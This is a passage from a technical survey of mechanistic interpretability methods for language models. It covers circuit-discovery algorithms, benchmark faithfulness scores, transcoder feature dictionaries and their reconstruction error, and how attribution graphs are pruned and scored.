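| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 |

At this size, only Edge Pruning does better than picking a name at random. On easier tests, with a single template or a choice between "he" and "she", ACDC and attribution patching do nearly as well until the circuits become very small. Edge Pruning also scales best to more data. With 100,000 prompts it took 51 minutes, because the number of training steps stayed the same. Attribution patching took 3.4 hours, and its circuit was slightly worse than with fewer prompts.

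Researchers have also applied these methods to models of different sizes. Conmy et al. and Bhaskar et al. ran ACDC on models no larger than GPT-2 small. Mueller et al. used attribution scores to select edges in models up to Llama 3.1 8B, and Bhaskar et al. trained masks for CodeLlama-13B.

The CodeLlama circuits show that a circuit can come close to the full model's accuracy and still behave differently from it. The 1,041-edge circuit's accuracy was less than three percentage points below the full model's, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the puzzles. Since the answers are true or false, the circuit must have changed about 6.4% of the model's answers from right to wrong and about 3.6% from wrong to right. A second circuit, with 1,464 edges, came from prompts that included worked examples. It was 87% accurate on such prompts, compared with 89% for the full model and only 75%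 for the first circuit.

### Ranking first, then training

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method before Edge Pruning to save time. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* and called the method HAP. They score every edge by attribution patching, discard those with very low scores, and use the remaining scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's masks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. Both circuits kept about 6% of the edges and were almost equally faithful, with KL divergences of 0.188 for HAP and 0.190 for Edge Pruning.

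HAP also kept the four S-inhibition heads, which attribution patching drops from small circuits because their individual scores are low. HAP uses those scores only for a lenient first selection, so the heads are still present during training, which can account for their effect in combination with others.

There is little evidence for HAP. Gu and colleagues tested it on one task and one small model, where it saved 22 minutes. Their circuit has about 1,950 edges, nearly twice as many as the IOI circuit found by hand, so keeping four particular heads is a fairly easy test. The first cut also relies on attribution patching, so an edge whose effect is wrongly estimated as close to zero is removed before training starts.

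### Faithfulness against the number of edges

Changing k, the threshold or the target size gives a series of circuits from the same method. Researchers plot the faithfulness of each circuit against the number of edges it keeps. With a good method, the curve rises steeply and then levels off.

*MechRL* reports points on such curves for GPT-2 small. It defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge ablated. The table shows how many edges ACDC needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, and how many greedy growth needed using EAP-IG scores. The last column gives the faithfulness of the 3,000 highest-scoring edges (9% of the graph), as a range where the study used several versions of the task.

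| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy growth (faithfulness) | Top 3,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 (0.98) | 1.00 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 (0.93) | 0.95–0.98 |
| Completing an acronym | 103 | 100 (0.91) | 0.99 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 (0.92) | 0.97 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 (0.91) | 0.93–0.99 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 (0.91) | 0.95 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 (0.90) | 0.85–0.92 |

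For the pronoun task, the curve flattens before 100 edges, and the next 2,900 add only 0.02. For IOI under greedy growth, it flattens at around 1,000. For Python documentation, even 3,000 edges leave 8% to 15% of the behaviour unexplained. Some behaviours are spread across even more edges. On naming a country's capital, ACDC got no higher than 0.72 at any threshold in the study. On induction, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text, a faithful circuit became possible only with about 16,000 edges, half the graph.

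Finding ACDC's smaller circuits took between 3,401 and 19,940 model runs per behaviour, while greedy growth needs no further runs once the edges have scores. A ranking can also put necessary edges below the cut. *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges, and 30% to 50% of the edges it kept would have been excluded by a top-k cut of the same size. Deleting those edges made the circuit less faithful on nine of ten behaviours.

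The 211-edge circuit for IOI is hard to reconcile with the results of Bhaskar and colleagues, whose ACDC circuit had five times as many edges and did worse than chance. The different measures of faithfulness explain some of the gap, but the prompts probably explain more. *MechRL* used 20 pairs of prompts per behaviour, while Bhaskar and colleagues used 30 templates and tested on sentences not used in the search. If the prompts exercise only a little of a mechanism, the circuit can be small even when the mechanism is not.

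### How MIB turns the curve into two scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) avoids choosing a single circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

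with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

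Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. A curve that stays at 0 until half the edges are included and then rises linearly to 1 would give these areas. This suggests that a random half of a model's edges recovers almost nothing.

Half of each integral's range covers circuits that keep 50% to 100% of the edges, and no one would try to read circuits that large. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range, and 1% is already 325 edges in GPT-2 small and about 16,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 1% of the edges and 1 from 2% onwards. Its CMD would be about 0.015, better than the 0.03 that EAP-IG scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, but none of its circuits small enough to read would work. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that the small circuits researchers interpret are faithful.

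The scores give a rough idea of where the curves bend in larger models. With EAP-IG in Llama 3.1 8B, CMD is 0.00 on two-digit arithmetic, so faithfulness must come close to 1 before the circuit has 1% of the edges. On the benchmark's harder set of school science questions, CMD is 0.22. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, circuits with up to a fifth of the edges can contribute at most 0.20 to CMD. The rest must come from larger circuits, so some circuits with more than 300,000 edges still have faithfulness below 1.

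MIB also shows that measuring each edge exactly does not guarantee a good circuit. Exact scores gave the best results for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they gave 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They used fewer prompts for the exact scores because the runs took so long, and testing one edge at a time has the limits described earlier.

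### Attempts to select edges better

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges from them. They rescored every edge on ten random resamples of the prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with a non-negligible score were positive in some samples and negative in others. The team therefore kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score was clear of a fixed threshold. This filter is more lenient than it sounds because they narrowed the interval by dividing the spread between resamples by √10. In a standard bootstrap, the undivided spread is already the uncertainty in the score.

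Ranking by absolute value can fill a circuit with edges that have negative scores, so their second change was to reserve a share of the places for the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute value. The best share differed between tasks and models, so they had to tune it each time.

The third change replaced greedy growth with integer programming, which looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score. Its constraints require every node in the circuit, except the input and output, to have an edge in and an edge out. This finds high-scoring edges that greedy growth would reach too late to include.

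The gains were small and uneven. Integer programming with the quota improved CMD in four of six model-task combinations, by no more than 5%, and made it about 15% worse for IOI in Gemma-2 2B. Integer programming with resampling improved CPR in four of six, by at most 11%. Resampling alone made CMD much worse for IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, raising it from 0.03 to 0.28 on the validation prompts. On the competition's private test, the team's combined method scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14 for plain EAP-IG.

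Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming produced circuits with much higher total scores than greedy growth did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the scores are the weak point. Adding up the scores also assumes that an edge's contribution does not depend on what else is in the circuit, and better scores for single edges would not remove that assumption.

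Another team, led by Philipp Mondorf, used EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, much as HAP does. According to Arad and colleagues, this raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.37 but left CMD at 0.03. Averaging the trained masks with three sets of attribution scores gave the best CPR in the competition on the three combinations the team entered. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall because the best method depended on the score. They did not compare running times.

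### Deciding when to stop

To interpret a circuit, a researcher has to pick one point on the curve. ACDC's threshold τ determines the circuit's size indirectly, while Edge Pruning lets the researcher set a target number of edges. Other researchers choose a level of faithfulness and take the smallest circuit that reaches it.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) sets that level at 85%. The paper examines how models distinguish people from things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. The score is the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections by EAP-IG, tried budgets from 30 upwards, and stopped at the first circuit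 to reach 85%. They counted all the links between two components as one connection.

They then tested the circuits on sentences from another dataset, where the possible answers were named people and things. The last two columns show accuracy on this test.

| Model | Connections kept | Faithfulness | New test, full model | New test, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 86% | 5% |
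| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 84% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 94% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 94% | 17% |

Percentages are a misleading measure of these circuits' sizes. Qwen's circuit has more than twice as many connections as Gemma's, although Punzo and colleagues describe it as much the smallest. It makes up only 1.74% of its graph, compared with 7% to 13% for the others, but Qwen has far more attention heads than Gemma. Llama's circuit may be larger than necessary, because it passed 85% by seven points and the gaps between the larger budgets grew in proportion to their size.

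Destroying the behaviour took far fewer connections than reproducing it. In all four models, removing the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model brought faithfulness below 0.06. No other set of 20 that the researchers tried did nearly as much damage. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and information about the verb seems to pass through it. Removing it stops everything downstream, but a circuit that reproduces the behaviour also needs the thousands of weaker connections that turn the information into a preference between nouns.

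### What the missing 15% may contain

The 85% is an average over prompts, so the circuit could recover 85% of the effect on every prompt, or all of it on most prompts and very little on a few. Accuracy helps distinguish these cases. Qwen's circuit scored the right kind of noun higher on 97% of the original test, so few of its shortfalls were large enough to reverse the answer.

Opposing effects can also cancel out in the average. If the omitted connections raise the score by 40% of the full effect and lower it by 25%, leaving them all out lowers the score by only 15%. The omitted connections can therefore matter much more than the drop in score suggests. This happened in the IOI circuit, where leaving out the negative and backup heads brought the circuit's score closer to the full model's.

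Before searching for circuits, Punzo and colleagues kept only the sentence pairs that a model got right, between 45% and 50% of all pairs. The 100% baseline against which they measured the circuits therefore excludes whatever caused the models' errors on the other pairs.

Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup mechanism by deleting the whole circuit and searching again in what was left. The new circuits had a faithfulness below 0.001. This is weak evidence that no backup exists, because the deleted connections included the most important paths from the input, and a backup that used the same paths would have stopped working too. The researchers also acknowledge that there could be redundancy spread over many connections.

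The circuits mostly failed the new test while the full models still did well, which is the clearest sign that the circuits are missing something important. Changing only the sentences or only the answers usually did less harm, although Qwen's circuit fell to 33% on the new sentences alone, where the full model scored 84%. When the researchers searched again with the original sentences and the named answers, the new circuits' connections only partly overlapped with those of the old ones, at about 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of the connections that the old circuits lacked may have belonged to the missing 15%. Others may have done nothing on the original prompts, in which case a 99% stopping rule would have left them out too.

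## Feature dictionaries and the part of the model they fail to reproduce

Most of the circuits described so far have whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. Such a circuit can be faithful and still explain little, because one MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and contributes to many behaviours. Feature dictionaries divide the layer into smaller parts that a person can often name. But a dictionary only approximates the layer it replaces, so an explanation built from features omits part of the model's computation even before anyone removes an edge.

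### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

Researchers turned to features because single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

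If that is right, features are better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder, one kind of feature dictionary, rebuilds a layer's activation from a few active features. These features describe what the activation contains but not how the model computed it, so a researcher still has to trace one feature's effect on a later one through the neurons in between. A transcoder avoids this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features replace the layer's neurons, so a researcher can trace the effect of one feature on another without going through those neurons.

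*Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x(k) be the residual stream at layer k. The feature activations there are

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) · x(k))

where E(k) is a trained matrix called the encoder. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The reconstructed MLP output at layer m adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

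ŷ(m) = D(1→m) · a(1) + D(2→m) · a(2) + … + D(m→m) · a(m)

Each D is a decoder matrix, which determines what the features of one layer write to another. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise

Σ ‖ŷ(m) − y(m)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum is the squared error between the reconstructed outputs and the real ones, y(m). The second penalizes active features. Here dᵢ holds all the decoder weights of feature i, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a larger error.

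A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation because each of its features can write to many layers. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, which keeps it strong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The CLT represented the whole chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the CLT may have merged steps that the original model performs separately. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not show.

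### The cost of training a dictionary

A CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers, so it can be much larger than the model it describes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers and eight billion parameters. Each of the paper's dictionaries has 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. With 666 decoder matrices and 36 encoders, each dictionary has about 94 billion parameters.

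*Circuit Tracing* estimates the compute needed to train feature dictionaries for two of Google's open models. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of two million features trained on a billion tokens would take about 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, five million features and three billion tokens would take about 3,844 H100-hours, which is more than five months on one H100 or two and a half days on 64. Both estimates assume the H100s run at half their peak speed, and each covers a single training run.

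Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. That is six times as many features and more than five times as many tokens as in the Gemma 2 9B estimate. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, training the dictionary would have taken roughly 120,000 H100-hours. Haiku's dimensions aren't public, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

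Once trained, a dictionary can be used on any number of prompts, whereas an exact edge search covers only one behaviour. By the rough estimate given earlier, an exact search on Llama 3.1 8B would take about two years on one H100, longer than training the dictionary for Gemma 2 9B.

The penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly, so reaching a particular number may take several training runs and more compute. Zhuo and colleagues fix the number in advance by keeping the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers. The decoders then process only those features, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

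### How much the dictionary misses

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for dictionary features and its attention layers kept. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement, with ten million features, predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases. To leave out trivial cases, Anthropic included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match is probably better on easy tokens, and the test did not cover tokens that the original model gets wrong.

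The figure is low partly because errors build up. Each layer after the first receives an input that earlier layers' errors have altered. The dictionary was also trained on the original model's activations, so these altered inputs are unlike its training data.

The error in reconstructing individual layers is smaller. The table gives this error, averaged across layers, for the two Anthropic dictionaries and two of the dictionaries Zhuo and colleagues trained.

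| Model | Features in dictionary | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, fixed number of features | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The Qwen dictionaries are far smaller than Anthropic's, which may account for much of their larger error. The JumpReLU dictionary is also a poor guide to Anthropic's method, because it used a different penalty and 41% of its features had stopped activating.

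For the Qwen models, the error is the share of variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Variance is a squared quantity, so an error of 27% understates how far off the output can be. The square root of 0.27 is 0.52, so the missing vector is typically about half as long as the output's deviation from its average.

The average also hides large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the error was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers and below 4% in the last, but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training move features towards the difficult layers lowered the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it in the last nine layers. High error in the middle layers is a problem because that is where *Circuit Tracing* found that abstract features tend to be, whereas features in early layers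 mostly respond to particular tokens and features in late layers mostly promote particular tokens.

A larger dictionary reduces the error but can make its features too narrow. Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A general "say 'during'" feature should be active on all of them, but the researchers found no feature that was. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, so they grouped similar features by hand.

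In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from decomposing whole models towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Anthropic may therefore not be the group that closes the remaining gap.

### How error nodes restore an exact match

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Anthropic therefore builds a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the dictionary missed. At every layer and token position, the researchers run the original model, subtract the reconstructed MLP output from the real one, and store the difference:

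error = y − ŷ

Adding this constant to ŷ gives y exactly, so every later activation and the final output match the original model's. Each stored difference becomes an error node in the attribution graph. The node has edges to later features, because the missing activation affects them, but no incoming edges, because the dictionary doesn't explain how that activation was produced.

The exact match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good. A dictionary whose features were all zero would also match exactly, because the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP output.

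*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for that prompt. Suppose one number in an MLP output is 10 and the dictionary gives 7, so the stored error is 3. On a second prompt, the true value is 4 and the dictionary gives 5. Adding the old error gives 8, which is further from the true value than 5 is. The same problem can arise when researchers change a feature on the original prompt, so they need to test the local model's response to interventions separately.

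Error nodes obscure the most on unusual prompts. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, but writes much of the request in scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refuses. The graph includes refusal-related features at the point where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graph therefore doesn't show whether Haiku worked out that the request was for malware or refused because the text looked like an attempt to get around its training.

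The researchers weren't surprised, because the dictionary had been trained on little text like this. But people who try to get harmful output from a model often use strange prompts, so dictionaries are likely to do worst on some of the cases that matter most for safety.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A CLT replaces only the MLP layers. The researchers record how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier position in the prompt, then treat these weights as constants. They do the same with the scaling factors in normalisation layers. With both fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear, and each edge has a definite value. The graph can show what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position.

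For some behaviours, the graph leaves out most of what a researcher would want to know. Anthropic asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answered B. The main path in the graph runs from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" to the output "B", but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

The researchers looked further by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The features probably affect which option later heads attend to, but the researchers could only guess at the details. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which redirect later heads' attention, would pose the same difficulty.

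*Circuit Tracing* reports many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". Its published case studies mostly cover behaviours where attention is not the main thing to explain, so their success is weak evidence that the graphs work for behaviours in general.

Explaining an attention weight is harder because the weight depends on two positions. A head compares a query from one token with a key from another, so the explanation has to cover pairs of features. If each token has about 100 active features, there are about 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of positions.

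Researchers have since tried several ways around this. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate dictionaries for the queries and keys in GPT-2, each with about 10 to 20 active features per token, which leaves 100 to 400 pairs to consider instead of 10,000. The research group OpenMOSS built Complete Replacement Models, which combine transcoders with a dictionary for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now draw graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. These methods bring attention into the graph, but an attention dictionary is another approximation that takes compute to train and has its own reconstruction error.

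Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads attend to far fewer positions. In the retrained model, 90% of the attribution in a graph came from 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, down from more than forty. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But these graphs explain the retrained model, so they help with a deployed system only if its developer trains it this way.

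### Using neurons directly

An explanation can use the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary. If it includes all of them, it reproduces the MLP outputs exactly and needs no error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* tried neurons as a baseline, setting those with activations below a threshold to zero, and found that they did much worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure. Results from Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons did worse partly because of the method used.

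They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Anthropic had used an activation threshold. They also changed earlier methods of this kind in two ways. First, they used the activations inside each MLP layer as the neurons. An MLP layer computes one activation per neuron, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output vector. Many earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the output vector as the neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated the effects with relevance patching (RelP) instead of integrated gradients. RelP took one backward pass instead of ten and found better circuits in almost every comparison.

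These changes produced the circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which were almost perfectly faithful and complete on subject–verb agreement. But the task is simple, and the test used 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each of four templates. It also ablated only neurons and left all the attention heads intact. When Arora and colleagues selected edges as well, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, roughly a hundred times as many as the IOI circuit has.

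They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, asking Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic found with a CLT in a different model, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups to look for.

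Some dictionary features may be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that read and write in almost the same directions as a single neuron. In the Gemma 3 family, these copies made up 58% of feature activity in the late layers of the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In one comparison of two training runs, 9,800 of about 32,000 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies. Most of the features that were not copies therefore depend on the training run, so it is doubtful that they are parts of the model.

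In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap address the original objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to the fact.

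Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire are more cautious. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one main function but some have several.

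Using neurons avoids the need to train a dictionary, but shrinking the explanation brings back some of the error. Most neurons are at least slightly active on a given token, whereas most features are exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which neurons to ignore. In the Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the prediction error on text by 2.9%. That average increase is small, but the increase could be much larger for a particular behaviour.

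In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than always guessing the average output. They then trained one small matrix per layer to correct the result, which adds a little training to a method that otherwise needs none. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

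Dictionaries still capture some things that neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was active on the right phrase about 76% of the time. The figure for neurons was close to zero, though it rose to 20% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons.

Neuron circuits don't explain attention either, because RelP also treats attention weights as constants. A neuron circuit for the multiple-choice question would still not show how the model chose 1945.

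## Cutting attribution graphs down to a readable size

Whether researchers use features or neurons, too many are active on a prompt for anyone to read the whole attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* reports millions of edges even for some short prompts. Anthropic's researchers therefore prune each graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They score the pruned graph by the share of the influence that the remaining nodes account for, which does not measure how well those nodes reproduce the model's behaviour. When another group ran two small models on only the 50 highest-ranked features per prompt, those features recovered about a third of the behaviour.

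### Calculating influence

An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input, which JumpReLU compares with the feature's threshold. Because a feature can also affect the output through other features, the pruning algorithm has to count indirect paths as well as direct edges.

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
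2. Add up paths of every length. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so A contains the direct edges, A² the combined strength of all two-step paths, and so on. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Use B to find each node's influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability. Keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence.
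4. Score each remaining edge by its value in A times the influence of the node it leads to. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

These settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Anthropic's researchers describe both thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph readable.

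For example, suppose that ten nodes lead to a single output. Feature F1 raises the output's logit by 6, F2 lowers it by 2, and F3 to F6 raise it by 0.5 each. The absolute values add up to 10, so the normalised edges to the output are 0.6 from F1, 0.2 from F2 and 0.05 from each of F3 to F6. The other four nodes are the input tokens T1, T2 and T3 and an error node E, which affect the output only through the features. F1 gets 0.8 of its normalised input from T1 and 0.1 each from T3 and E. F2 gets all of its input from T2. F3 to F6 each get 0.4 from T2 and 0.2 each from T1, T3 and E.

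The influence of T1 is then 0.6 × 0.8 through F1, plus 4 × 0.05 × 0.2 through F3 to F6, or 0.52 in total. The same calculation for every node gives this ranking:

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.60 | 30% |
| T1 | 0.52 | 56% |
| T2 | 0.28 | 70% |
| F2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| T3 | 0.10 | 85% |
| E | 0.10 | 90% |
| F3, F4, F5, F6 | 0.05 each | 100% |

Four nodes account for 80% of the influence, so the algorithm keeps them and removes the other six. This leaves four edges, and the 98% threshold keeps all of them.

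Taking absolute values hides whether a feature raises or lowers the logit. F3 to F6 have only 10% of the influence, but they contribute 2 of the features' net effect of +6 on the logit, so removing them cuts that effect by a third. If each had lowered the logit by 0.5 instead, the net effect would be +2, and removing them would double it. The influences in the table and the pruned graph would be the same in both cases. *Circuit Tracing* also mentions setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. F2 would then have no influence, since its only outgoing edge is negative.

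### The completeness and replacement scores

Besides the completeness score introduced earlier, Anthropic uses a stricter replacement score. In a pruned graph, both scores count the removed nodes as errors, along with the error nodes. Let I(v) be the influence of node v, with I = 1 for the output, and let e(v) be the share of v's normalised input that comes from errors. Then

completeness score = Σ I(v) · (1 − e(v)) / Σ I(v)

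where both sums run over the output and the features in the graph. The replacement score is the combined strength of all paths that run from an input token to the output without passing through an error or a removed node.

In the pruned example, the output gets 0.2 of its input from removed features, and F1 gets 0.2 of its input from T3 and E. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) / 1.8, or 0.82. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.68.

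The completeness score is higher because it counts each step separately. If features and tokens account for 80% of the input at every step of a three-step chain, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. Longer chains widen the gap. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Anthropic's cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Paths tend to be longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders.

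Anthropic published the following results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, while cutting from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. A graph small enough to take in at a glance is therefore in the range where removing each further node lowers the score most.

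The same threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the 80% cut to a diffusion model with separate streams for images and text. The graphs for text features were smaller than those for image features before pruning but larger afterward, because more of the text features had a substantial share of the influence.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic's researchers therefore pick out the parts that interest them, combine similar features into groups called supernodes, and publish a diagram with a handful of boxes. They deliberately didn't score these diagrams, which often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. So the published scores apply to a larger graph than the one in the diagram.

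Neither score involves switching off the removed nodes and running the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone. An edge records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that relates them, which a researcher would need to predict the effect of changing the first node.

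### Limits applied before pruning

Computing the edges into a feature takes a backward pass, so building the full graph for a long prompt can take too much time and memory. *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to build only part of it. The search starts at the output and finds the nodes that feed it. It then repeatedly picks the nodes with the highest estimated influence and computes their inputs, treating unexplored nodes as errors. It stops after exploring a set number of nodes.

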